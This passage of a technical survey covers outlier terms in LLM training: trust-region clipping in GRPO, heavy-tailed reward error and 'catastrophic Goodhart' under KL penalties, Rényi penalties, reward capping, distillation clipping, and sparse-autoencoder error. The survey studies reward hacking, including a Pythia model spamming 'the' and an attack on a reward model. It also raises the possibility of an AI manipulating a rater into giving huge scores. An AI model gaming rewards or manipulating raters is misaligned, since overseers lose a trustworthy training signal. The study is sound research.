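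Tian and colleagues' final method drops the whole response if any of its tokens is a trigger. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of about 1.5 on average. DeepSeek's similar rule averages the log-ratios over a bad response and drops the response if the average shows too large a fall in probability. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single trigger with a ratio of 0.0001 changes the average by only 0.009, so DeepSeek's rule could easily miss it. The rule may still be adequate for DeepSeek's samples, which are less stale.

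### Rare tokens and large shifts in probability

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the ratio poorly measures how much a model has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and clipping stops the update, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range, although 19% of the probability has moved. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. Rare tokens' ratios are also unreliable because the programs that generate text and the programs that train on it compute slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters.

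To find the harmful updates, Qi and colleagues trained a small model without clipping on 1,460 problems it could already solve, and training collapsed. They then blocked only the updates in bad responses where a token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more since the model wrote it. This kept training stable, although it blocked at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking only the updates where the probability had fallen by 0.8 or more did not keep training stable.

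This looks like outlier domination in which the outliers are large changes in probability rather than extreme ratios. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is harmful by this measure, although its ratio of 0.33 is not extreme. A fall from 0.01 to 0.000001 would make a token one of Tian and colleagues' triggers, but Qi and colleagues' rule would not apply to it. The two experiments are therefore compatible. In both, the damage came from lowering the probability of tokens in bad responses, and the smallest ratios did not identify the harmful updates themselves. The experiments differ on whether a rule for single tokens is enough, which may depend on how stale the samples are.

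Qi and colleagues tested a common technique that caps the ratio's weight but keeps the update, and training collapsed sooner than with no cap. They suspect that the cap mostly weakens rare tokens and so biases the gradient. Zhang and colleagues removed the weight altogether without harm, but they kept the clipping. This suggests that which updates are blocked matters more than how heavily the rest are weighted.

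Qi and colleagues also found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster when they removed the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower one led to fast early progress and then a decline. Their own method blocks an update when the token's probability has changed too much in absolute terms, regardless of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. In five larger experiments, models learned faster with this method than with GRPO, and training stayed stable, while the comparison methods often became unstable or collapsed.

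## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the limits of a KL penalty

A KL penalty can fail even when it is calculated exactly instead of estimated from single tokens. Designers add the penalty because a learned reward always contains errors, and they hope the reward will be accurate for the outputs of a model that stays close to the reference model. But the KL divergence depends only on how the probabilities change, not on the size of the rewards. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can gain an enormous average reward from a tiny change in its probabilities.

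### The catastrophic Goodhart theorem

Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is an output's true utility and $X$ is the error. They combine two facts about the outputs of the reference model:

- If $U$ is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a model whose average measured reward exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below $\varepsilon$.
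- If $V$ is light-tailed, then a model with a KL divergence close to zero has an average utility close to the reference model's.

Some models therefore reach an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small penalty and no real improvement over the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word, since the model ends up no worse than the reference.

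The theorem also assumes that each token choice has a deterministic effect and that the reward depends only on the finished output. Both hold when a language model writes a text and a reward model scores it. The error and the utility don't have to be independent. But if the utility is heavy-tailed too, a small KL divergence hardly restricts what value it could take.

A second theorem shows that if $X$ and $V$ are light-tailed and independent, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution, then the average utility of the best model grows without limit as the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero. For example, suppose utility and error are both Gaussian with mean zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. The best model then has an average utility of $4/\beta$ and an average error of $1/\beta$, so four-fifths of the reward it gains is utility. Strictly, the theorem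 needs tails lighter than every exponential, as Gaussian tails are, because with an exponential tail the objective has no maximum once $\beta$ is small enough.

### How the construction works

Suppose the reference model earns a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Rewards above one million then have a probability of $q=10^{-12}$. We build a new model that produces such outputs with probability $p=0.001$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Within each of the two regions, all probabilities change by the same factor, so the KL divergence has only two terms:

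$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\approx0.0207-0.0010\approx0.02.$$

The average reward rises by at least about $0.001\times10^6=1{,}000$. With a higher threshold, we can both increase the gain and reduce the penalty. In the table, $p=1/\sqrt t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability | New probability | Reward rises by at least about | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 0.020 |
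| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 0.0027 |
| $10^{10}$ | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 0.00034 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.00004 |

This works because the gain is proportional to $t$, but the penalty depends on the logarithm of how rare the outputs were. If the tail were exponential, with $\Pr(U>t)=e^{-t}$, that logarithm would also be proportional to $t$. The same change at $t=10^6$ would then produce a KL divergence of about 1,000 instead of 0.02.

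A larger $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem, because when the reward is heavy-tailed, the highest possible value of the KL-penalized objective is infinite for every $\beta$. That value is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{U/\beta}]$, where the expectation is over the reference model's outputs. This is the tilted loss from earlier with a tilt of $1/\beta$.

In the first row of the table, 999 outputs in 1,000 come from the ordinary region. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post about the result, warns that such a model could be difficult to tell from the reference model by watching its outputs. A commenter objected that a model can hardly learn this behaviour in training without encountering the extreme rewards, which would be trivial to catch as outliers. The post's author agreed that the criticism was fair, but was still concerned about future training methods that people can't inspect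 as easily. The example also supports the objection, because the reference model would need about a trillion attempts to produce one reward above a million, so training would have to reach such outputs through smaller improvements.

The theorem proves that these models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, so utility may grow too. They are more pessimistic about programs that adjust $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. A model trained this way can increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, which adds little KL. Once the average reward is large, the model can also give up some quality in ordinary answers and use the KL this frees to exploit slightly more often, which adds far more reward than the lost quality provided.

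### Best-of-n and an artificial error

Instead of training the model, best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, so matching the first row of the table would take an $n$ of about a billion. But this limit doesn't guarantee that the selected answers are useful.

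Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent utilities and errors, raising $n$ from 1 to 65,536. The utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. With Gaussian errors, utility kept rising with $n$. With log-normal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, utility rose and then fell. The decline began when $n$ was about 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and near the top of the range in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, utility never rose much above zero.

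The decline is an instance of the principle of a single big jump, where the error is the one large term. Kwa and colleagues prove that if we select outputs with $U\ge t$, their average utility returns to its original value as $t$ grows. They assume that error and utility are independent, that the error is subexponential, and that utility's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of $t$. If the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit.

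Kwa and colleagues also used PPO to train Pythia 1B, a language model with one billion parameters. They used an ordinary reward model to stand in for true utility and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The program adjusted $\beta$ to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but contained "the" more often than usual. Later the model wrote "the" over and over, and the measured reward passed one billion. This confirms that a KL target may not prevent reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its designers want. But Kwa and colleagues had built the error into the reward, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

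### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether existing rewards have heavy tails, using two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, which is closer to how a reward model is used in training.

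The rewards looked approximately Gaussian for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on text from Llama. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier suggested a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest values, was consistent with a light tail.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a model could instead produce only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

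This is good evidence that these two models don't produce the rewards the theorem requires. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, since a better search might find higher scores and both models are small by current standards. A light-tailed reward also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, because heavy tails in $X$ and $V$ could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

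### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails have not prevented reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that strong optimization of a learned reward eventually lowers true quality, which could not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. Critics of the theory have argued that this dependence is the more likely cause of failure in practice, since a reward often works in ordinary situations and breaks down in unusual ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post in the same series, acknowledges that independence fails in real life, for example because more complicated plans may both have larger effects and be harder to evaluate.

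Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the average error is zero at every level of utility. Utility is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. An output has a one in a billion chance of being excellent enough to earn a reward above 6, and about a one in 800 chance of being ordinary and earning that reward through a large error. Selecting for high reward therefore mostly finds ordinary outputs, and the average utility of the selected outputs can't rise much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.) If the error had the same spread at every level of utility, average utility would grow without limit, so making the reward more accurate for the best outputs makes optimization worse in this example.

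When the error depends on the goal, selecting for a high measured reward can also lower the goal instead of merely failing to raise it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of the strong form, in which the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. If the error's tail is $1/x^2$, selecting outputs with a measured reward above 100 lowers the average goal from 1 to about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of $1/x^3$, the average falls to about 0.000001. The lighter tail makes the outcome worse here because an equally large error occurs only where the goal is even lower.

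An upper limit on the reward doesn't remove this problem. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards between 0 and 1 whose errors change which answers get which scores but not the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence of the best model then depends only on $\beta$, and an answer with score $u$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. As $\beta$ falls, only the highest scores matter. If the reward reverses the order of the best half of the answers, the model's win rate against the reference model eventually falls to 50%. If the highest scores go to the worst 1% of answers, the win rate falls below 1%, even if the reward ranks all the other answers correctly.

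Their remedy is to make the reward more accurate for the best answers. They used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and refined them by showing a language model pairs of strong answers and asking what distinguished the two answers in each pair. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics. On general prompts, its win rate against the stronger Qwen3-8B rose from 31.3% with the initial rubrics to 39.7% with the refined ones, and on health questions from 21.7% to 34.4%. Refining the rubrics with one pair of great answers also helped more than using one pair of good ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which made the comparison consistent, but people might have judged the answers differently.

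### Rényi divergence

If heavy-tailed errors are the problem, a different penalty can help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the limit of the Rényi divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while the Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratios and then takes the logarithm, so a very large ratio affects it much more. In the first row of the table above, the extreme outputs become a billion times as likely. They contribute $0.001\times\log10^9$, or 0.02, to the KL divergence. For $\alpha=2$, the average ratio is about $0.001\times10^9=10^6$, and its logarithm is 13.8. Over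 the four rows, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 13.8 to 27.6, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

The two penalties also lead to different models. With KL, an output's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$. With a limit on the Rényi divergence, the factor is proportional to

$$\max(U-t,\,0)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the limit determines the threshold $t$. An output with a reward a million above the threshold gets a million times the weight of one that is 1 above it when $\alpha=2$, and a thousand times the weight when $\alpha=3$. Zhang and colleagues say that cutting off the factor at the threshold limits the influence of extreme rewards. But the cut-off removes outputs with low rewards, and it is the slower growth above the threshold that restrains the extreme ones.

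Their main guarantee covers rewards whose distance from the mean exceeds $x$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-(x/C)^k}$. The exponent $k$ is the reciprocal of the tail parameter in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, so values below 1 allow heavy tails. For any model $\pi$ and reference model $\pi_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]\le C\left(2^{1/k}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+c\big]^{1/k}+2\right),$$

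where $c$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $k$. (The formal condition on the tail is slightly stronger.) Measured reward therefore can't grow without limit at a fixed Rényi divergence, as it can at a fixed KL divergence. The bound is loose, however. With $k=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$, the constants in the proof allow a rise of about $335\,C$ even when the divergence is zero and the true rise must be zero. It also applies only to measured reward and doesn't guarantee any utility.

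The bound doesn't cover power laws such as the $1/t^2$ example, but Hölder's inequality, which bounds averages of products, gives one that does. If the minimum reward in that example is 1, the reference model's average reward is 2, and a model with a Rényi divergence of 1 from it at order 3 has an average reward of at most 4.9.

*Correlated Proxies* gives a related guarantee for true reward, using the $\chi^2$ divergence, which satisfies $D_2=\log(1+\chi^2)$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that measured and true reward have a correlation of $r>0$ on the reference model's outputs. If $\tilde R$ is the measured reward and $R$ the true one, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those outputs, the guarantee is

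$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\ge\frac1r\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r=0.9$ and $\chi^2=1$, a rise of one standard deviation in measured reward guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations. This result doesn't require independent errors, which makes it more relevant to the failures described above. But it does require finite variances, and the guaranteed gain disappears if the model moves far from the reference without a correspondingly large rise in measured reward.

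Zhang and colleagues also show that best-of-n has a Rényi divergence of at most $\log n$ for every order. Its measured reward therefore grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/k}$, and they conclude that it avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. Utility fell in Kwa and colleagues' simulations, but the two findings are compatible because a slow rise in measured reward can still consist entirely of error.

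### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A small reward model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B provided the reward, and a stronger one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, measured quality on 128 held-out prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised each reward to a power $\kappa$ of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With $\kappa=8$, a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of the answers stays the same.

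With the KL penalty and these heavy-tailed rewards, measured quality rose and then collapsed, although the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, quality typically rose and then levelled off. Quality also levelled off when Zhang and colleagues instead added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward, but they list only orders 2 to 10 for that test, so there is no KL run for comparison.

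A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 prompts. The attacker's token IDs were passed directly to the reward model, which has a different vocabulary, so the same IDs stood for different text. Such attacks can find nonsense that earns very high rewards. A separate OpenAssistant reward model scored the decoded text as a check on quality. With a KL penalty, the target reward kept rising while the check score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and the check score levelled off. The rewards also had a lighter upper tail than with KL, especially at order 4.

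The attack is the more realistic test because its extreme rewards came from weaknesses in an actual reward model. But both experiments used $\beta=1$ for every order. The Rényi divergence between two models never falls as the order rises, so the same $\beta$ gives a stricter penalty at order 10 than with KL. That extra strictness may explain some of the added stability, so a fairer comparison would tune $\beta$ separately for each order.

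GRPO may also have weakened the effect of the heavy tails. It normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. With four answers per prompt, as in the first experiment, this limits each rescaled reward to at most about 1.7.

### Where heavy-tailed rewards could come from

Suppose a rare exploit adds $R$ to the reward and has a log-probability of $-L$ under the reference model. Using it with a small probability $p$ adds about $pR$ to the average reward and at most about $\beta pL$ to the KL penalty, so it is worthwhile roughly when $R>\beta L$. For the best sequence found against Starling, this requires $\beta$ below about 0.0014. An exploit with a reward of a million and a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ would be worthwhile for any $\beta$ up to about 36,000. The theorem would matter in practice only if a future reward grew much faster than the logarithm of an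 output's rarity, training found the extreme outputs, and the extra reward was mostly error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests several possible sources of heavy-tailed reward error. Investment returns and wealth are heavy-tailed, and exploits in physics simulators can produce values thousands of times larger than normal. If a person or another model gives ratings with no upper limit, an AI system might manipulate the rater into giving an enormous one.

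Rewards for faster computer code already have some of these features. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model to speed up GPU programs. On 250 tasks, the median speed-up was 1.42 times, the mean 3.12 and the maximum 120, so one program accounted for about 15% of the summed speed-up. The developers use another model to check sudden jumps in reward for cheating. They also smooth and clip large rewards, including legitimate ones.

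Other projects also limit this kind of reward. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speed-up and caps the reward at a 16-fold speed-up. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps it at a fourfold speed-up and reports that the exact cap makes little difference. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), rewarding set performance milestones produced faster programs than rewarding the raw speed-up, with a similar share of programs correct under both.

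The limit has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a designer limits the average reward instead, a few extreme outputs can bring the average close to the limit with almost no increase in KL divergence. The model then has no incentive to improve its other answers. Limiting each reward can also remove part of the true utility, such as the huge gains and losses of a stock-trading system. If those were clipped, the system would have no incentive to take them into account.

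## Distillation and sparse autoencoders: large terms with little content

When a loss measures how closely a model matches a target, a large term means only that the match is poor at that point, whereas an extreme reward should at least mean an extremely good output. A wrong step in a proof can produce the same loss as a preference for "thus" over "so".

### Disagreement between teacher and student

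Distillation trains a language model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another model, the teacher. The usual loss at each position is the forward KL divergence, $\sum_v p_v\log(p_v/q_v)$, where $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$. Training averages this loss over positions. The penalty for leaving a reference model has a similar formula, but in distillation, matching the other model is the goal itself. In the on-policy version, the student generates the texts and the teacher provides its probabilities at every position.

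A small share of tokens can supply most of the loss. In *RECAL*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pruned two Qwen3 models, removing parts of each network to make it smaller, and measured how far each pruned model's predictions diverged from the original's. Within a response, the 20% of tokens with the largest divergence accounted for about 82% of the total. That share varied by about one percentage point either way across the two models and three pruning methods.

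A Pareto distribution with $\alpha\approx1.14$ would be equally concentrated, whereas the top fifth of an exponential distribution holds only 52% of the total. But many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are so predictable that their divergence is close to zero. This raises the share of the other tokens even without a heavy tail, so the concentration doesn't prove that the tail is heavy.

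Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Evidence*, found nearly the same concentration in the training signal. For each token the student generated, they measured the absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which determines the token's weight in the gradient. The 20% of tokens with the largest differences accounted for about 80% of the total. This figure comes from 200 samples and a single pair of models, a pair they chose because it shows the effect most clearly.

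Distillation can shrink the largest terms while leaving them on the same tokens. When Jiang and colleagues retrained a pruned model to copy the original, the average divergence on the fifth of tokens that pruning had damaged most fell from 2.11 to 0.63. The next fifth ended at 0.21. The most damaged fifth still accounted for 69% of the remaining divergence.

### Stylistic words and pointwise clipping

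In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens have the large terms. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that also saw a reference solution to each mathematics problem. They used keyword lists to sort the tokens into three groups: stylistic words (such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore"), mathematical tokens (such as numbers, operators and the word "equation"), and everything else. The table shows the average divergence per token.

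| Model | Stylistic | Mathematical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Stylistic words had 6 to 13 times the divergence of mathematical tokens. Part of the reason may be that the teacher was in Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student answered directly. When both answered directly, the divergence on stylistic words was lower but still far above that on mathematical tokens.

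Zhao and colleagues concluded that style was dominating the training signal. Their remedy, pointwise clipping, caps each token's term at a fixed value $\tau$ before adding up the terms:

$$\sum_v\min\left(p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v},\ \tau\right).$$

They compared training with and without clipping on Qwen3-1.7B, using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found that clipping prevented a fall in accuracy. With clipping, 100 training steps raised the model's average score on three competition benchmarks from 37.1% to 42.5%. But the comparison with unclipped training covers only one model and one benchmark, and they did not tune $\tau$. They also warn that performance can collapse beyond 100 steps.

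Zhao and colleagues' averages in the table also don't establish that style dominates the total, which depends on how many tokens of each kind there are. Xiao and colleagues counted 4,170 words that steer the argument, such as "therefore" and "instead", and 76,777 mathematical tokens. The steering words had 1.62 times the average disagreement and the mathematical tokens 0.94 times, but there were so many mathematical tokens that they contributed over ten times as much disagreement in total. The two studies used different models and measures, so this doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues.

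### How clipping reverses the correction

*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more serious problem with pointwise clipping, which can push the student away from the teacher on the tokens where the student most needs correcting.

Suppose the student has started to repeat a phrase. The next token can continue the repetition, stop it, or do something else. The teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\tau=0.05$, the terms are:

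| Next token | Teacher | Student | Exact term | Clipped term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.168 | −0.168 |
| stop | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.277 | 0.050 |
| other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.109 | −0.118 |

The student should stop more often, and the large term for "stop" pushes training in that direction. Clipping makes this term constant, so it has no gradient. The terms for "repeat" and "other" still have gradients, and each term falls when its token becomes more likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, raising the combined probability of those two tokens lowers the probability of "stop".

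The gradient makes this precise. A language model first computes a score, or logit, for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $P_A$ be the teacher's total probability on the tokens whose terms are below the cap, which is 0.6 here. The derivative of each loss with respect to token $i$'s logit is

$$\text{exact: }\ q_i-p_i,\qquad\text{clipped: }\ \begin{cases}P_A\,q_i-p_i & \text{term below the cap}\\ P_A\,q_i & \text{term above the cap.}\end{cases}$$

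Training moves each logit against its derivative:

| Next token | Exact derivative | Effect | Clipped derivative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat | 0.20 | lowers it | −0.08 | raises it |
| stop | −0.20 | raises it | 0.12 | lowers it |
| other | 0 | none | −0.04 | raises it |

For a token above the cap, the clipped derivative is always positive, so training lowers its logit even though the student already gives it too little probability. The direction of the update also reverses for a token below the cap if the student's probability is between $p_i$ and $p_i/P_A$. "Repeat" is in this range, since 0.7 lies between 0.5 and 0.83.

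Huang and colleagues then worked out that, as long as the same tokens stay above the cap, the clipped loss is lowest when those tokens have zero probability and every other token $i$ has probability $p_i/P_A$. In the example, the student with the lowest loss repeats with probability 0.83 and never stops. Its clipped loss is $0.6\log0.6+0.05\approx-0.26$. A perfect copy of the teacher has a higher loss, 0, so clipping causes a preference reversal. With a cap of 0.05, dropping any single token to which the teacher gives more than about 5% probability also gives a lower loss than copying the teacher exactly.

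The reversal begins only when a term exceeds the cap, so a student close enough to the teacher still gets the right correction. But the cap applies much sooner to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. The term for "Stop" reaches the cap when the student's probability falls from 40% to 35%, while the term for a token with a teacher probability of 1% reaches it only when the student's probability is below 0.007%.

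Pointwise clipping can push the student the wrong way because it removes some of the terms in a sum that has its minimum at the teacher's probabilities only when all the terms are present. Capping the total divergence at each position would avoid this because a position above the cap would have no gradient, though the student would then learn nothing there. Gradient clipping also avoids the problem because it shortens a step without changing its direction.

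### Repetition in clipped and unclipped runs

Huang and colleagues trained four pairs of Qwen3-4B models for 200 steps. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used clipping. The pairs differed in whether the student and the teacher were in reasoning mode. During training, the clipped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many responses that ended in endless repetition as the unclipped runs did. The table shows the final 2025 AIME results, in percent.

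| Student's mode | Teacher's mode | Accuracy, clipped | Accuracy, unclipped | Repetition, clipped | Repetition, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | reasoning | 54.4 | 57.2 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| reasoning | direct | 2.2 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 1.7 |
| direct | direct | 60.0 | 60.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| reasoning | reasoning | 45.8 | 51.7 | 30.3 | 1.1 |

The model had an accuracy of 64.5% before training, so none of the runs improved it. Clipping clearly increased repetition, but it can't explain the whole loss of accuracy, because the unclipped models also got worse. Each condition had only one run.

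Late in training, when a clipped student first began to repeat itself, its total probability on the tokens that would break the repetition was only 41% to 70% of the teacher's. Most of the teacher's total came from tokens above the cap. In the unclipped runs, the two totals were about equal. Huang and colleagues say that these results support their proposed mechanism but can't establish it as the cause.

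These results don't necessarily contradict the benefit that Zhao and colleagues reported. Their training ran for 100 steps on responses of at most 1,024 tokens. In three of the four pairs here, responses could reach 18,432 tokens, which leaves far more room for repetition to develop. Clipping also delayed a collapse in one case, with the student in reasoning mode and the teacher answering directly. After 25 steps, the clipped model still scored 59.2%, while the unclipped model scored 4.7% because it had stopped marking the end of its reasoning and the grader found no answer.

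### Large disagreements worth learning from

A large term can also mark what the student needs to learn. Xiao and colleagues point out that a common way to focus distillation is to train only on the tokens where the student is most uncertain, which are mostly connectives and other words where the argument could branch. When the student confidently writes a wrong intermediate result, this method misses it because the student's uncertainty is low, even though its disagreement with the teacher is high.

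The method first selects the most uncertain 20% of tokens. It then adds a fifth of the rest, favouring tokens where the model's internal state resembles its state at one of the uncertain tokens and where the teacher disagrees strongly. The similarity criterion is meant to exclude tokens that merely differ in style or follow from an earlier error. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a student with 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 14 billion.

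| Tokens used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 18.33 |
| Uncertain tokens only | 18.82 |
| Uncertain tokens, plus those with the most disagreement | 19.36 |
| Uncertain tokens, plus the most similar ones | 19.65 |
| Uncertain tokens, plus those that score high on both | 20.07 |

Adding the tokens with the most disagreement therefore helped, whereas it would have hurt if large terms were only noise. Adding the similarity measure helped further, which suggests that some of the large terms were noise. The differences are small, and some rest on very few answers. On the 2024 AIME, the final method scored 4.58% (11 of 240 answers correct), and selection by disagreement alone scored 1.67% (4 of 240).

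Zhao and colleagues wanted to restrain stylistic words, including "since", "therefore", "however", "instead" and "wait". Xiao and colleagues classed all five as words that steer the reasoning, and found that such words matter for training. A keyword list isn't enough to determine which view is right, because "instead" may mark a change of strategy in one sentence and nothing much in another.

Jiang and colleagues provide evidence from pruning. To decide which parts of a network to remove, a pruning method usually runs the model on sample texts, measures how much each part contributes, and averages over tokens. Jiang and colleagues instead weighted each token by its divergence after a trial pruning, so the most damaged tokens counted most, which is the reverse of trimming. After they removed about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters and retrained it, the model averaged 48.5% on three years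 of AIME problems, compared with 41.7% for the best standard method. Before retraining, the scores were 25.7% and 2.2%.

The standard methods used prompts as their sample texts, while the new method used the original model's responses, so the choice of text may explain some of the gain. Scores for following instructions fell in all eight comparisons. But protecting the most damaged tokens preserved a lot of mathematical ability, which suggests that those tokens were not mainly a matter of style.

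### Sparse autoencoders and massive activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) matches a different target. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer, called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers train an SAE to rebuild each activation $x$ from a few learned directions, called features:

$$\hat x=\mu+\sum_j z_j\,d_j.$$

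Here $\mu$ is a fixed starting point close to the average activation, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognizable concept, such as French text or a legal citation. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ averaged over tokens. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total variance of the activations.

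A squared error gives most weight to the largest activations. In many language models, a few coordinates take huge values at a few token positions, often the first. Early layers produce these values, called massive activations, which can be almost the same whatever the text. They cause tokens in later layers to attend more to those positions than to others.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They call the variance in all other directions the content.

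If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{dominant}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{content}}.$$

An SAE usually rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{dominant}}$ is close to zero and

$$\frac{U_{\text{content}}}{U_{\text{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

When $w=0.9$, the true error on the content is ten times the reported error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so the true error is about 890 times the reported error. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on this model explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the content unexplained. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model they measured.

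| Model | Dominant direction's share (%) | Total unexplained (%) | Content unexplained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.67 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 |

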